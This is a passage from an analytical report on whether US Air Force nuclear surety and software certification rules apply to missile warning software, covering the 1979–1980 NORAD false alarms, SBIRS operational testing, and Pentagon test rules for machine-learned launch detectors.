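| 2.2.5 | Any other software that interfaces with software in the categories above | Only if it connects directly to such software |

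The phrase "monitor the use of a nuclear weapon" probably doesn't cover a satellite that watches a Russian missile, although it could if read apart from the rest of the manual. Under the Air Force's general guidelines in the manual, software should monitor the current state of the nuclear weapon system and allow only permitted changes of state. This refers to the American weapon, whose state would typically include whether a bomb is locked in place.

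The argument from the word "target" is somewhat better, because an attack assessment could influence which targets the President chooses. But the Air Force requires an independent check of software that carries targeting data "within the delivery platform", meaning the aircraft or missile, while launch reports go to command centers.

Paragraph 2.2.5 is potentially the broadest. It covers software that interfaces with software in one of the first four categories. Read literally, it extends only one step beyond those categories. This limit matters because the ground station's computers send data through chains of other computers, and after enough steps almost any military network might connect to a launch control center.

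Applying paragraph 2.2.5 to the detection software would also have little effect. The paragraph refers readers to regression testing, which would not show whether the software can tell a rocket from sunlight.

The Space Force's role in missile warning does not change this result. The software manual applies to the Space Force until that service publishes its own guidance, and the Space Force reads references to an Air Force wing as references to a delta, its equivalent unit. The nuclear certification instruction also names the Space Force. But both documents concern nuclear weapons and nuclear weapon systems, so including the Space Force adds organizations that must comply but does not extend the rules to more software. An Air Force instruction makes the Space Force's chief operations officer responsible for the capabilities and personnel that the service provides for NC3 (U.S. Air Force,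 2021). A Space Force unit can therefore have a nuclear command and control mission without operating a nuclear weapon system.

The Air Force Safety Center decides which of the manual's requirements apply, so it could interpret them more broadly. But the question would normally reach the center only if a warning program's manager submitted an impact statement.

### Human intent and the mission planning exemption

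The strongest textual reason for excluding missile warning is that a Critical Signal begins only when an authorized person acts to engage a critical function. At least three human decisions separate a report of an attack on North America from that point: the NORAD commander's assessment, the President's order and the crew's action at the controls.

The manual's closest parallel to warning software is aircraft mission planning software, which it exempts from certification. That software produces targeting data that an operator later enters into the weapon system. The Air Force protects targeting data as a Critical Signal, so the planning software's output eventually becomes part of one. The case for excluding warning software is stronger, because a launch report only helps someone decide whether to give an order and never becomes part of a Critical Signal.

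The exemption is a limited precedent because it appears in a note about aircraft mission planning and does not generally exempt everything that informs an operator. It may exist only because planning software handles data to target a weapon, which paragraph 2.2.1 would otherwise cover.

Some kinds of information are also easier to check than others. An aircrew might compare coordinates with a written order, whereas a President with a few minutes to decide cannot examine the infrared data and has to rely on the officers who assessed them. This is a good reason to want reliable warning software, but it does not affect the textual argument, because the Air Force bases the exemption on the operator's action, not on the operator's ability to notice a mistake.

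The manual can cover software even when a person makes the decision. Software that shows a guard a possible intruder near a weapon normally needs NSATE, even though the guard decides how to respond. Like missile warning software, it detects a threat and informs a person. But security is one of the four surety standards, and no standard requires the President to have accurate information about an attack. Missile warning is therefore excluded because of what the standards cover as well as how a Critical Signal is defined.

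### The navigation rule

The manual does cover some sensors. A missile's navigation sensors help determine whether the weapon's fuze can become active, and nobody reviews their readings before that happens. The Air Force therefore expects an NSATE for any component that provides navigation information, with two exceptions that the program office must justify in writing.

The first exception covers navigation data that can only block a Critical Signal and is not used in navigation validation. An example might be a position check that prevents a bomber from releasing a weapon outside a permitted area. A false reading could stop an authorized release, which is mainly a reliability problem. If the check failed to block a release, the weapon's other safeguards would still be in place.

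The second exception covers independent sources that rely on different physical phenomena. These sources may be exempt from NSATE, but the software that combines them will most likely need NSCCA. Even if both sensors correctly show that a missile is far off course, a programming error in that software could make the combined result show it on course, and the missile could then pass navigation validation.

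If the Air Force applied the same rule to dual phenomenology in missile warning, the results would be as follows:

- The infrared system and the radars might not need NSATE where both cover the same area, because they rely on different phenomena.
- Two infrared satellites viewing the same area would not qualify for the exception, because they rely on the same phenomenon.
- The software that correlates infrared and radar reports would most likely need NSCCA.

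The detection software at Buckley would be part of the infrared source. It might not need NSATE for launches that a radar would also detect, but it would for launches in areas without radar coverage. The strictest check would apply to the other software that later combines the reports.

The comparison shows that the Air Force knows how to review a sensor network and which part deserves the most attention, but it does not mean the surety rules cover missile warning. Navigation software needs these checks because its output feeds a Critical Signal directly, whereas warning software sends its output to people.

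### Networks that carry warnings and launch orders

The boundary is less clear when warning and weapon control share equipment, as they would if a single network carried launch reports to commanders and launch orders to missile crews. *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations*, a U.S. Air Force doctrine document, quotes a joint definition of the nuclear command and control system that includes both the systems that distribute emergency action messages and the systems for tactical warning and attack assessment.

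Software that carries a launch order appears to "transmit data to launch" a weapon, which would put it within paragraph 2.2.1. But that paragraph applies only as clarified in the manual's chapter on Critical Signals, where authorization is the *entry* of a code into the permissive action link or a similar device. On this reading, an order traveling to the crew still comes before the Critical Signal, even though a missile system cannot have enough information to launch until the order arrives. The opposing argument is that the order already carries the intent of an authorized person, the President. The public text does not settle the question.

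Even if the order counted as a Critical Signal, most of the network might avoid the strictest check, because relays that cannot interpret or usefully alter an encrypted order have no safety impact on it. Warning software would therefore not come under review just for sharing a cable with the order. But a program that displays launch reports would need NSCCA if it ran on the same computer as nuclear critical software and used the same unprotected memory. The Air Force also requires encryption, digital signatures or similar protection for updates to a weapon's critical software. If the network carried such updates without that protection, any system that could modify them might need NSCCA.

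In all these cases, reviewers would examine how the warning software could interfere with a weapon's commands. A display program that never interfered with a launch command could pass even if every attack it displayed was false.

### The Air Force's NC3 weapon system

The Air Force's terminology can make the surety rules seem broader than they are. *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2019), an Air Force instruction on managing NC3 equipment, describes an "NC3 weapon system" called the AN/USQ-225. It consists of the radios, terminals, messaging systems and conferencing systems through which the President exercises command over nuclear forces, installed in command centers, aircraft and launch facilities. The Air Force grouped them so that one command could manage them, but calling the group a weapon system does not make it a nuclear weapon system as the Department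 of Defense defines the term.

The Air Force lists early warning radars and planning systems as examples of equipment that nuclear command and control needs but that the AN/USQ-225 communications system does not include. Communications satellites and some other links are "external dependencies", which the Air Force considers only for integration, testing and certification. Elsewhere in the instruction, the Air Force treats ITW/AA, the attack warning and assessment system, as a separate capability that supports the NC3 mission.

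The AN/USQ-225 has its own form of approval, *mission worthiness* certification, which is different from nuclear certification. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's NC3 office grants it after a technical assessment that the system will perform "in a known and understood manner". It covers the communications equipment but not the radars.

Some command and control equipment needs nuclear certification. In its safety rules for the airborne launch control system, the U.S. Air Force cites a July 2016 agreement on nuclear certification of the launch control center aboard the E-6 aircraft. Crews can use that equipment to launch Minuteman missiles, so it directly affects a critical function. Launch control centers on the ground are certified as part of the missile system.

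Whether equipment needs nuclear certification apparently depends on what it does and where it is installed, not on whether it belongs to NC3. Under the U.S. Air Force's certification instruction, items installed in a missile launch control center count as nuclear-certified items. A message terminal there could be part of both the AN/USQ-225 and a certified missile system. An identical terminal at a warning ground station would probably not need certification.

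### Automatic links from warning to forces

Warning software would have a stronger claim to coverage if its output changed something about the nuclear forces without a person's decision. The links below are hypothetical, and their likely treatment is an inference from the software manual:

| What a warning triggers automatically | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| An alarm that sends bomber crews to their aircraft | Outside the manual, because an alarm activates no critical function |
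| Loading a preselected target into a missile | Within the manual, because the software handles targeting data |
| Satisfying a condition that the missile requires before it accepts a launch command | Probably within the manual, with NSCCA for the software that checks the condition |
| Pre-arming a weapon | Within the manual, which prohibits it without an operator's action |

A false automatic alarm could still send bombers into the air, and other countries might mistake their takeoff for preparation for an attack. The weapon system safety rules would govern how crews handled any loaded bombers, but not the accuracy of the warning that launched them.

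The third link is the hardest to classify. Suppose a missile accepts a launch command only if the warning network also reports an attack. The warning software could not launch the missile alone, because the crew would still have to act. The link would add a safeguard, like the navigation check that can only block a release, but a false attack report during an unauthorized launch attempt would remove that safeguard. The software inside the missile that checked the report would probably be nuclear critical, since it would help validate a launch command. The warning software that produced the report would at least interface with the missile software, and the Safety Center would have to decide whether the warning software needed more than regression testing.

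Moving a human decision can therefore change which rules apply to a program, even if its code stays the same. The manual doesn't cover an attack report that an officer reads, but may cover the same report if a missile's computer receives it directly.

### The certification list

The Master Nuclear Certification List should offer a way to check these inferences, but outsiders cannot easily find out whether it includes any warning equipment. The list is on a military website, and the software manual refers readers to the Nuclear Weapons Center for a copy.

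The certification instruction provides some indirect evidence. The Air Force requires certification for equipment and software that "handle, maintain, or operate" nuclear weapons or nuclear weapon systems, and detection software does none of these. Officials run nuclear-related acquisition programs through two portfolios, one for strategic systems and one for fighters and bombers, and neither is an obvious place for a missile warning ground station. The Air Force also had a separate NC3 portfolio by 2019, but that passage of the instruction does not name it, even after the March 2026 revision.

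Another, broader sentence in the instruction requires certification before anyone uses equipment "to support unit nuclear mission operations". Missile warning does support the nuclear mission in an ordinary sense. But in context the phrase most likely refers to units that have nuclear weapons, because the instruction requires commands to ensure that units with a nuclear mission use only certified items in operations involving those weapons.

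### The limits of the public record

Two classified documents, the Department of Defense's directive S-5210.81 and Presidential Policy Directive 35, could change the answer. The Air Force's 2019 instruction shows parts of the presidential directive, from which it takes several definitions. The directive defines the nuclear command and control system as the capabilities needed to ensure the authorized use and termination of nuclear operations. The system must also guard against accidental or unauthorized access to weapons and prevent loss of control, theft and unauthorized use. These protective goals are close to the surety standards, but they apply to the whole command and control system rather than to individual nuclear weapon systems.

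Missile warning is clearly part of nuclear command and control. The Air Force, citing an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, lists five essential functions of that system: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. Monitoring includes collecting and assessing information about an adversary's forces. Classified rules for the safety of nuclear command and control could therefore cover warning software without treating it as part of a nuclear weapon system.

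Public references to S-5210.81 reveal little about what it requires. The Department of Defense cites it as the basis for overseeing the physical security of critical command and control facilities and platforms. The department does not publish a list of those facilities. Even if a ground station were on the list, guarding it would not involve checking its detection software. The full definition of the NC3 system is also classified, so outsiders cannot confirm exactly which sensors it includes.

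If S-5210.81 required warning software to go through the ordinary nuclear certification process, the public documents that govern the process would probably contain some sign of it, such as a category of software, an acquisition portfolio or a reference to the Space Force's warning programs. The scope provisions contain no such sign, which is reasonable evidence against such a requirement. It is much weaker evidence against a separate classified review, which could have its own criteria and reviewers and not appear in the Air Force's public manuals.

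## The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

Between November 1979 and June 1980, the computers at NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado repeatedly gave false warnings of Soviet missile attacks. The causes were test data in a live system and a failed part that altered messages. Surety reviewers look for both kinds of problem, but the command post did not have to meet the surety criteria.

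NORAD was still developing its new computer system, the 427M, while using it to watch for attacks. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes the system as having 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. The 427M sent warnings to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, an alternate center in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

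These posts also received some data directly from the satellites and from radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. Duty officers at the posts could therefore compare NORAD's report of a submarine attack with what the sensors showed, as Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

When a report looked suspicious, the duty officers at the four posts held a *missile display conference*. They held 1,622 in 1979, of which only 78 concerned a possible threat to North America. A *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior officers and started measures to protect the forces. The highest level, a *missile attack conference*, would have included the President, but nobody had convened one.

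### 9 November 1979

NORAD was testing 427M software with a simulated Soviet attack when the simulated data appeared on the regular warning display. Early press reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary, calls that account a distortion. NORAD's commander, Lieutenant General James Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff four months later that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure in the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

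The display showed a mass attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the event to President Carter in a memo that White House aide William Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. According to Brown, more than 200 of the missiles were submarine-launched, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false.

Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies that a real attack would not have produced. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine-launched missiles. Brown wrote that officials judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force history note *November 9, 1979* says that the test data flowed for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to give its assessment.

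By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the President's airborne command post, without the President or the defense secretary aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

NORAD had seen the danger of testing on a live system before the alarm. Its officers told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer but were refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, Brown prohibited connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. In September 1980, NORAD began using a $16 million test facility that was physically and electrically separate from Cheyenne Mountain.

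Another error with test data occurred before the facility opened. In a March 1980 memo published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Staff describes a test on March 6 in which an operator at Buckley gave a satellite ground station in Australia the wrong switch setting. The station then transmitted test data as real. The test team recognized the mistake, and no forces reacted.

### 3 and 6 June 1980

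NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In late May 1980, the minicomputer that prepared them began to replace some of the zeros with 2s, at random and differently for each command post. Investigators blamed a faulty 46-cent chip.

The first false display, on May 28, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The June 3 alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time and lasted much longer. The timings below come mainly from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter.

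| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| Soon afterwards | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference, and 220 missiles appear that have supposedly already landed |
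| 32 | A threat assessment conference, convened in the meantime, ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers had three reasons to doubt the displays. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different attacks on their screens. NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, never showed any missiles, but NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

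Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the right people had recognized the error within two to three minutes. The alert still lasted half an hour. Hart and Goldwater write that the Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Instead, the conference triggered the takeoff of Pacific Command's airborne command post under standard procedure, after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The aircraft stayed in the air for several hours. According to a fact sheet that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski (1980), sent to Brown, the President's own command aircraft taxied into position but did not take off.

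Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that an aide woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then raised the number to 2,200, and called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski planned to phone the President. Gates blamed an exercise tape, and the National Security Archive dates the incident to November 9, but the hour and the larger number fit June 3 better.

After June 3, NORAD installed a program to catch the fault if it returned. Engineers then put the computers back into their June 3 configuration to reproduce the error, while the system was still connected to the other command posts. They reproduced it on the afternoon of June 6. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and Maryland's showed 2,020. The new program did not stop the false messages, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

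NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. GAO lists June 6 among the threat assessment conferences. However, the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the response stayed below the level of a threat assessment conference.

The diagnosis of a faulty 46-cent chip was not certain. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests. Random 2s also do not explain the 6 missiles on the Pentagon's display, or the 9,000 that the display in Maryland had shown on May 28.

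### Remedies

NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This gave all the command posts the same information, but NORAD lost some of the displays it used for detailed attack assessment. Engineers and commanders also made more permanent changes:

- The message that checks the lines no longer has spaces for missile numbers.
- Programs trace each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matches the input. A *cyclic redundancy check*, a value calculated from the message's contents, lets the receiver detect later changes.
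- NORAD can see what it is sending, and an alarm sounds whenever it transmits an attack warning.
- SAC's duty officer must, under most conditions, compare NORAD's report with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. In June he had orders to alert them on any indication of attack.
- The command posts keep a voice line open so that they can quickly identify a false display.

Technicians also checked more than 3,000 wires and corrected wiring errors, although nobody linked those errors to the false alarms.

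GAO attributed the false alarms to procedural errors and insufficient software checks of outgoing warnings. This is more convincing than blaming the chip alone, because chips will always fail occasionally and the message format turned a small failure into a report of an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarized by the National Security Archive, argues more broadly that officials blamed cheap components and individual mistakes to avoid admitting that the organization had designed parts of the system badly. In 1985, GAO found that false reports had not stopped and that the computers at NORAD and the other commands still did not process data identically.

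Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, but GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The record supports the senators on what happened, since SAC never ordered a bomber to take off. However, the sensors showed no attack, and there was no immediate military crisis. Sagan argues that officers might have gone further if the false warnings had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

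### The failures against today's surety criteria

The comparison below is analysis. It asks what today's surety criteria would have done if they had applied to NORAD's computers.

| Criterion | 9 November 1979 | June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected message formats | Would have caught it only if the display could verify that data came from a live sensor, because the test data was in the correct format | Would have caught it if the protection was added before the message reached the faulty minicomputer |
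| Hardware fault detection | Probably not, since nobody identified a hardware fault | A check of the output could have caught it, but a watchdog timer probably would not, because the minicomputer kept running |
| Control of the certified configuration | Probably would have prevented it, because connecting test equipment changes the configuration | Would not have stopped a chip from failing in an approved machine |
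| Independent verification | Might have found the path from the test equipment to the live display | Probably would have found the weak message format, but could not have predicted when the chip would fail |

The rule that applies most directly to the June failures is that two flipped bits must never turn one valid weapon command into another. In common character codes, "0" and "2" differ by a single bit, so one wrong bit could turn a report of no missiles into a report of an attack. NORAD removed this weakness by giving line checks a separate format.

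A check value can expose an error only if it is calculated before the error occurs. Suppose the main computer reports 000 missiles and the faulty minicomputer changes this to 200. If the minicomputer then calculates the check value, the value will match the false number and SAC's computer will accept the message. If the main computer calculates the value first, SAC's computer will detect the change.

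The fault rule for weapon software, which requires a failing computer to stop its Critical Signals, would be harder to apply to warning computers. A warning computer that stops sending leaves commanders without information, possibly during a real attack, so it needs a backup or a direct link to the sensors. The failure on June 6 also shows that engineers can write a check for a fault they have just seen and still miss it when it recurs.

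Under the surety rules, crews need specific approval to train or troubleshoot with a real nuclear weapon. A similar rule for the live warning system would have required NORAD to get explicit permission for the November test and for the June attempt to reproduce the fault. Once the Pentagon's duty officer had convened the threat assessment conference on June 3, none of the four criteria in the table would have kept Pacific Command's aircraft on the ground, because its takeoff procedure depended on the conference and not on the accuracy of the warning.

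### Data handling and judgement

In all these cases, the sensors correctly showed no attack. The false warnings arose when computers mixed simulated data with real data or changed a number in transit. GAO considered such failures preventable.

GAO was less optimistic about an error on October 3, 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. It wrote that false launch reports could happen again because no system can be built to cover every exception. *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979), written two days after the event, found no evidence of a malfunction and noted that the software should have been able to distinguish an object falling out of orbit from a missile.

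Message checks would not have caught the Mount Hebo error, because the computers correctly transmitted a wrong interpretation. Independent verification might have caught it, but only if the team had tested a similar object. Another White House memo from that period, published by the National Security Archive, describes how chilling it was to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system". A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence. The track was real, but the object was again falling space debris.

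A learned launch detector could make the same kind of error as the Mount Hebo radar. The failures of November and June provide little evidence about how often it would do so, but they are more relevant to the computers around it. A fault could corrupt the detector's inputs, parameters or outputs, as the chip corrupted the missile counts, and engineers would have to keep simulated test attacks off live displays.

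The failures also suggest that operators would find an error hardest to recognize if it looked plausible and appeared at every command post. In June, random numbers and disagreement between the posts helped to expose the fault. A learned detector that mistook sunlight for a rocket might send every post the same plausible launch report. This would be more like the November alarm, which officers could not dismiss until they had checked the sensors. If the same detector also processed the satellite data that each post received directly, those data would repeat the error, and officers might have to wait for radar data.

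## The rules that govern missile warning software

Missile warning software has its own approval system, separate from nuclear certification. US Strategic Command decides whether a sensor's data may enter ITW/AA, the system that warns leaders of an attack on North America. The command relies heavily on operational tests, in which military crews use the new equipment on real and simulated launches. Several sets of general Pentagon rules on safety, cybersecurity and testing also apply, and one of them has specifically covered machine-learned components since December 2024.

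### Certification by Strategic Command

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) gives the clearest public account of who certifies changes to missile warning systems. It assigns duties across the whole NC3 system. Strategic Command's commander must certify or decertify any new or modified hardware or software "within, or interfacing with," ITW/AA, after reviewing and approving the change with the commander of the US element of NORAD. Strategic Command issues the certificate, and NORAD's US element receives a copy.

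The word "interfacing", read literally, extends this rule to a new command-post display that receives ITW/AA reports and sends nothing back. Under the surety rules, software that merely connects to critical software may need only regression testing.

According to Hayes, Strategic Command's J65 office certifies data from the SBIRS infrared satellites for use in ITW/AA and the Theater Event System. The Theater Event System warns troops abroad and is not part of ITW/AA.

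Certifying individual parts does not prove that the whole system works, so Strategic Command must also test ITW/AA from end to end every year. It has 90 days to send the results to the Joint Staff, NORAD's US element and the commands with nuclear forces. A separate status report is due each August.

Systems that carry launch orders need a different certificate. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, reviews the systems' test results and recommends whether to certify them. The Joint Staff's operations directorate then decides. A network that carried both warnings and launch orders could need both certificates.

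The charter dates from 2007, and some of these duties may have moved since then. US Space Command, which the Pentagon re-established in 2019, has taken over much of the missile warning mission. The charter is too old to show whether the command also took over certification.

### SBIRS in testing

SBIRS reached its users in stages, and each major stage needed its own tests. An early stage was its first sensor in a highly elliptical orbit, which gives a long view of the far north. Gandara (2008), public affairs chief of the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, reported that the center met some test requirements with data from the system's trial period. Strategic Command was able to certify the system eight weeks early.

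The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, later reported on three larger releases:

| Release | Dedicated test | Reported faults and gaps | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectivity 5, which added the first geosynchronous satellite | September 27 to October 11, 2012 | A deficiency affecting suitability, and problems with information security | Strategic Command was to use the results for ITW/AA certification |
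| Block 10, a new ground system | June 12 to August 30, 2016 | Cybersecurity problems, with details classified | The Air Force accepted it in December 2016 |
| Block 20, improved ground software | April 8 to July 12, 2019 | Results below the required threshold on some measures, and no means of imitating some threats | The Air Force accepted it on August 29, 2019 |

The 2012 entry, DOT&E's *SBIRS*, is the most favourable. The system detected and reported every real and simulated missile event in the test periods. The new satellite's scanner looked at each location twice as often as the older satellites did. This gave analysts more data points while a missile's motor was burning, which made them more confident about the type of missile. DOT&E rated the release operationally effective, but would call it suitable only once the Air Force had fixed the deficiency.

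In a later report, DOT&E said the Air Force had carried out one of nine earlier recommendations, was working on five and had made too little progress on three. By 2016, the Air Force had completed or made significant progress on all nine.

DOT&E's *SBIRS High* describes how the Air Force tested the Block 10 ground system by running it alongside the old one. Testers watched how the new system handled real events, fed it simulated satellite data and played back recordings of earlier events. Because the old system kept operating, the country did not depend on the new software during the trial.

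Block 20's software suppressed clutter and background in the sensor data so that crews could detect dimmer targets. Air Force testers published their classified report on August 28, 2019, and the service accepted the software the next day. DOT&E's 2019 entry, *SBIRS*, shows that the Pentagon office was still evaluating the data and had not yet published its own classified report. The office initially judged that Block 20 had performed well despite the missed thresholds. Missing a threshold in operational testing therefore does not automatically stop a release, because the threshold serves as evidence for the official who accepts the system.

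The mobile ground system, meant to keep warning available during a nuclear war, took much longer. In 2016 the Air Force planned to deliver it in late 2019. The Space Force announced its acceptance in April 2025.

Testers can learn much more about missed launches than about rare false alarms. If a system detects 300 out of 300 launches, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95 percent upper limit on its miss rate at about 3 ÷ 300, or 1 percent. If the same system produces no false alarms during a 15-day test, the length of the 2012 test, the upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3 ÷ 15 per day, or one every five days. A test as long as Block 20's, 96 days, would lower that limit to one every 32 days. Playbacks and simulations add many more hours, but only for conditions that testers had already recorded or thought to include.

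### Control of later changes

Strategic Command controls changes to warning software through configuration control boards, which approve changes to the system's design. Two 2011 instructions, Strategic Command's SI 534-22 and NORAD's NI 10-3, cover changes and tests in ITW/AA. Neither is widely available to the public, but the 21st Space Wing's *Operations Maintenance Scheduling* (2017) shows how the controls worked at the warning radars.

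An outside agency that wanted to test new software at a radar site had to submit a worksheet listing the procedures, objectives, people and equipment involved. For the two main categories of test, it had to coordinate with the site at least six weeks ahead. A unit that controlled ITW/AA testing also held a weekly meeting to coordinate the tests.

The last checks came on the day of the test. If the testers had not contacted the site's test manager an hour before the start, the site cancelled the test. The site then asked the command center for approval 30 minutes before the test and again five minutes before. The schedule also stated how quickly the radar could return to normal operation if the command center recalled it.

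These rules address the kind of mistake that put a simulated attack on NORAD's displays in 1979. The danger remains because crews still need to practise on simulated attacks. One warning squadron had standing permission to run a "Mass Raid" tape every other Wednesday to verify its system.

Other controls apply when operators release a report. In peacetime, a theater warning operator must take two separate actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. Site commanders may reduce this to one action in a crisis or war. Strategic Command's 2011 warning instruction, as Hayes quotes it, also defines the errors that crews must correct or explain:

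- a *false report* describes an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release;
- a *mission failure* is a valid missile event that the operator did not release;
- a *double release* gives one missile two track numbers, so that it looks like two;
- *mistyping* puts an event in the wrong category, for example by reporting a theater missile as a strategic one.

If a fault in the system keeps producing errors, the theater unit can disable its outgoing links until someone fixes it.

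### System safety

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety, dates from May 2012. Under it, engineers list a system's hazards, rate the severity and likelihood of each, reduce the risks, and ask a responsible official to accept the risk that remains. The worst severity category includes any death. The lowest probability band above "eliminated" covers hazards with less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring over the life of an item.

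For software, engineers instead combine the severity of the possible harm with the amount of control the software has. The result is an index from 1 to 5 that determines how much analysis and testing the software needs.

Unlike the nuclear criteria, this scheme explicitly includes software that only informs people. One category covers software that produces safety-critical information for important decisions, where several independent safeguards exist. A launch detector whose warnings radar operators always check might belong there. Because an error could contribute to a catastrophe, its index would be 2, and engineers would have to analyse its requirements, architecture and design and test it in depth. If there were no independent safeguard and an operator had to act on the display immediately, the index would probably be 1, and engineers would also have to analyse the code.

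It is unclear whether a program office would apply the scheme to a false attack warning. The standard covers mishaps, which it defines as events that cause *unintentional* death, injury or damage. As under the surety standards, a launch ordered after a false warning would count as deliberate. The office could list only hazards such as electric shock at the ground station. It could also treat the false report itself as the hazard, which seems the better reading for a system meant to inform life-and-death decisions. DOT&E's published reports on SBIRS do not describe a safety analysis of either kind.

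### Cybersecurity authorization

Before a military computer system can operate, an *authorizing official* must accept its cybersecurity risk. The program office selects protective controls, assessors check them, and the official grants or refuses an authorization to operate. Monitoring continues afterwards, and a significant change can require a new decision.

Operational testers assess security separately. *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires their tests to use representative users in a realistic environment. The tests may also cover network defenders, maintainers, help desks and other systems that exchange data with the one under test. Examining only the program's code might miss an intruder's route into a warning computer through a maintenance account.

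Block 10 gives some idea of how the two kinds of check work together. DOT&E sent classified memoranda about SBIRS cybersecurity to three Air Force commanders in May 2016 and to the Secretary of the Air Force in June. It recommended assigning dedicated staff to defend the system and testing security earlier, so that engineers would have time to fix any problems. The Air Force accepted Block 10 that December. The public reports do not specify which problems remained.

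In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a framework meant to replace periodic paperwork with more automation and continuous monitoring. Faster authorization would help a warning program install security fixes, but it would not show whether the software can distinguish a rocket from sunlight, because a detector that is secure against intruders can still confuse the two.

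### Operational testing and the Joint Staff's criteria

Operational testing comes closest to answering that question. The Air Force's test center is separate from the program office that buys the system, and DOT&E reviews the center's plans for major programs. Neither normally inspects all the source code, which a nuclear verification team must do.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, which conducts this outside review, to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The legal duty to test major systems remained, but a smaller office can examine fewer of them closely.

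The Joint Staff adds technical performance criteria specific to nuclear command and control in an instruction called CJCSI 6811.01. The Defense Information Systems Agency analyses whether existing and planned systems meet them. The criteria are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include a maximum rate of false warnings.

The surety rules extend to missile warning. In a review of the ground radars in ITW/AA, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2016) cited the criteria as a source of requirements, along with the two classified documents at the top of the surety rules, Presidential Policy Directive 35 and directive S-5210.81. The review covered the radars' physical condition and found that some spare parts did not meet specifications. It is good evidence that the classified directives impose requirements on warning sensors, but it does not show that they require a surety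 check of the software.

One sentence in the Joint Chiefs' charter also resembles a surety standard. It says improvements to the NC3 system must provide timely warning and ensure that "no action other than presidential-intended action will be taken". The charter assigns the National Security Agency to analyse how an enemy might take over or exploit the system. The Defense Information Systems Agency must recommend defenses, including against a "cognizant agent", which presumably means a knowledgeable insider. These provisions do not require anyone to search warning software for sabotage.

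### The test manual for AI

The main Pentagon rules for testing machine-learning components are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024. It supplements *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the general instruction on operational testing, issued the same day. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, which would include a launch detector trained on labelled examples.

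The manual appears to cover systems that only advise. It defines an AI-enabled system as any software or equipment that operates wholly or partly using AI, and its definition of AI includes making predictions and recommendations. One paragraph on scope mentions algorithms that "enable autonomous decision-making", which could suggest a narrower scope, but another covers AI-enabled systems bought through the normal acquisition process without that condition. The manual would apply to a contractor's new detector for the Buckley ground station, but might not apply to a tool that a warning squadron wrote for itself.

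Developers and testers use four sets of data. The developers fit the model to training data and adjust its settings with validation data. They share a third set with the testers so that both can measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth set to themselves, and it must not contain any example from the other three. It should include unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs.

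The secret test set serves the same purpose as the secrecy rules in nuclear verification. But the test data may be synthetic, and data for a large nuclear attack would have to be, since no satellite has ever recorded one. If the developer and the testers used the same simulator, a mistake in how it models rocket plumes could appear in both the training data and the secret test set.

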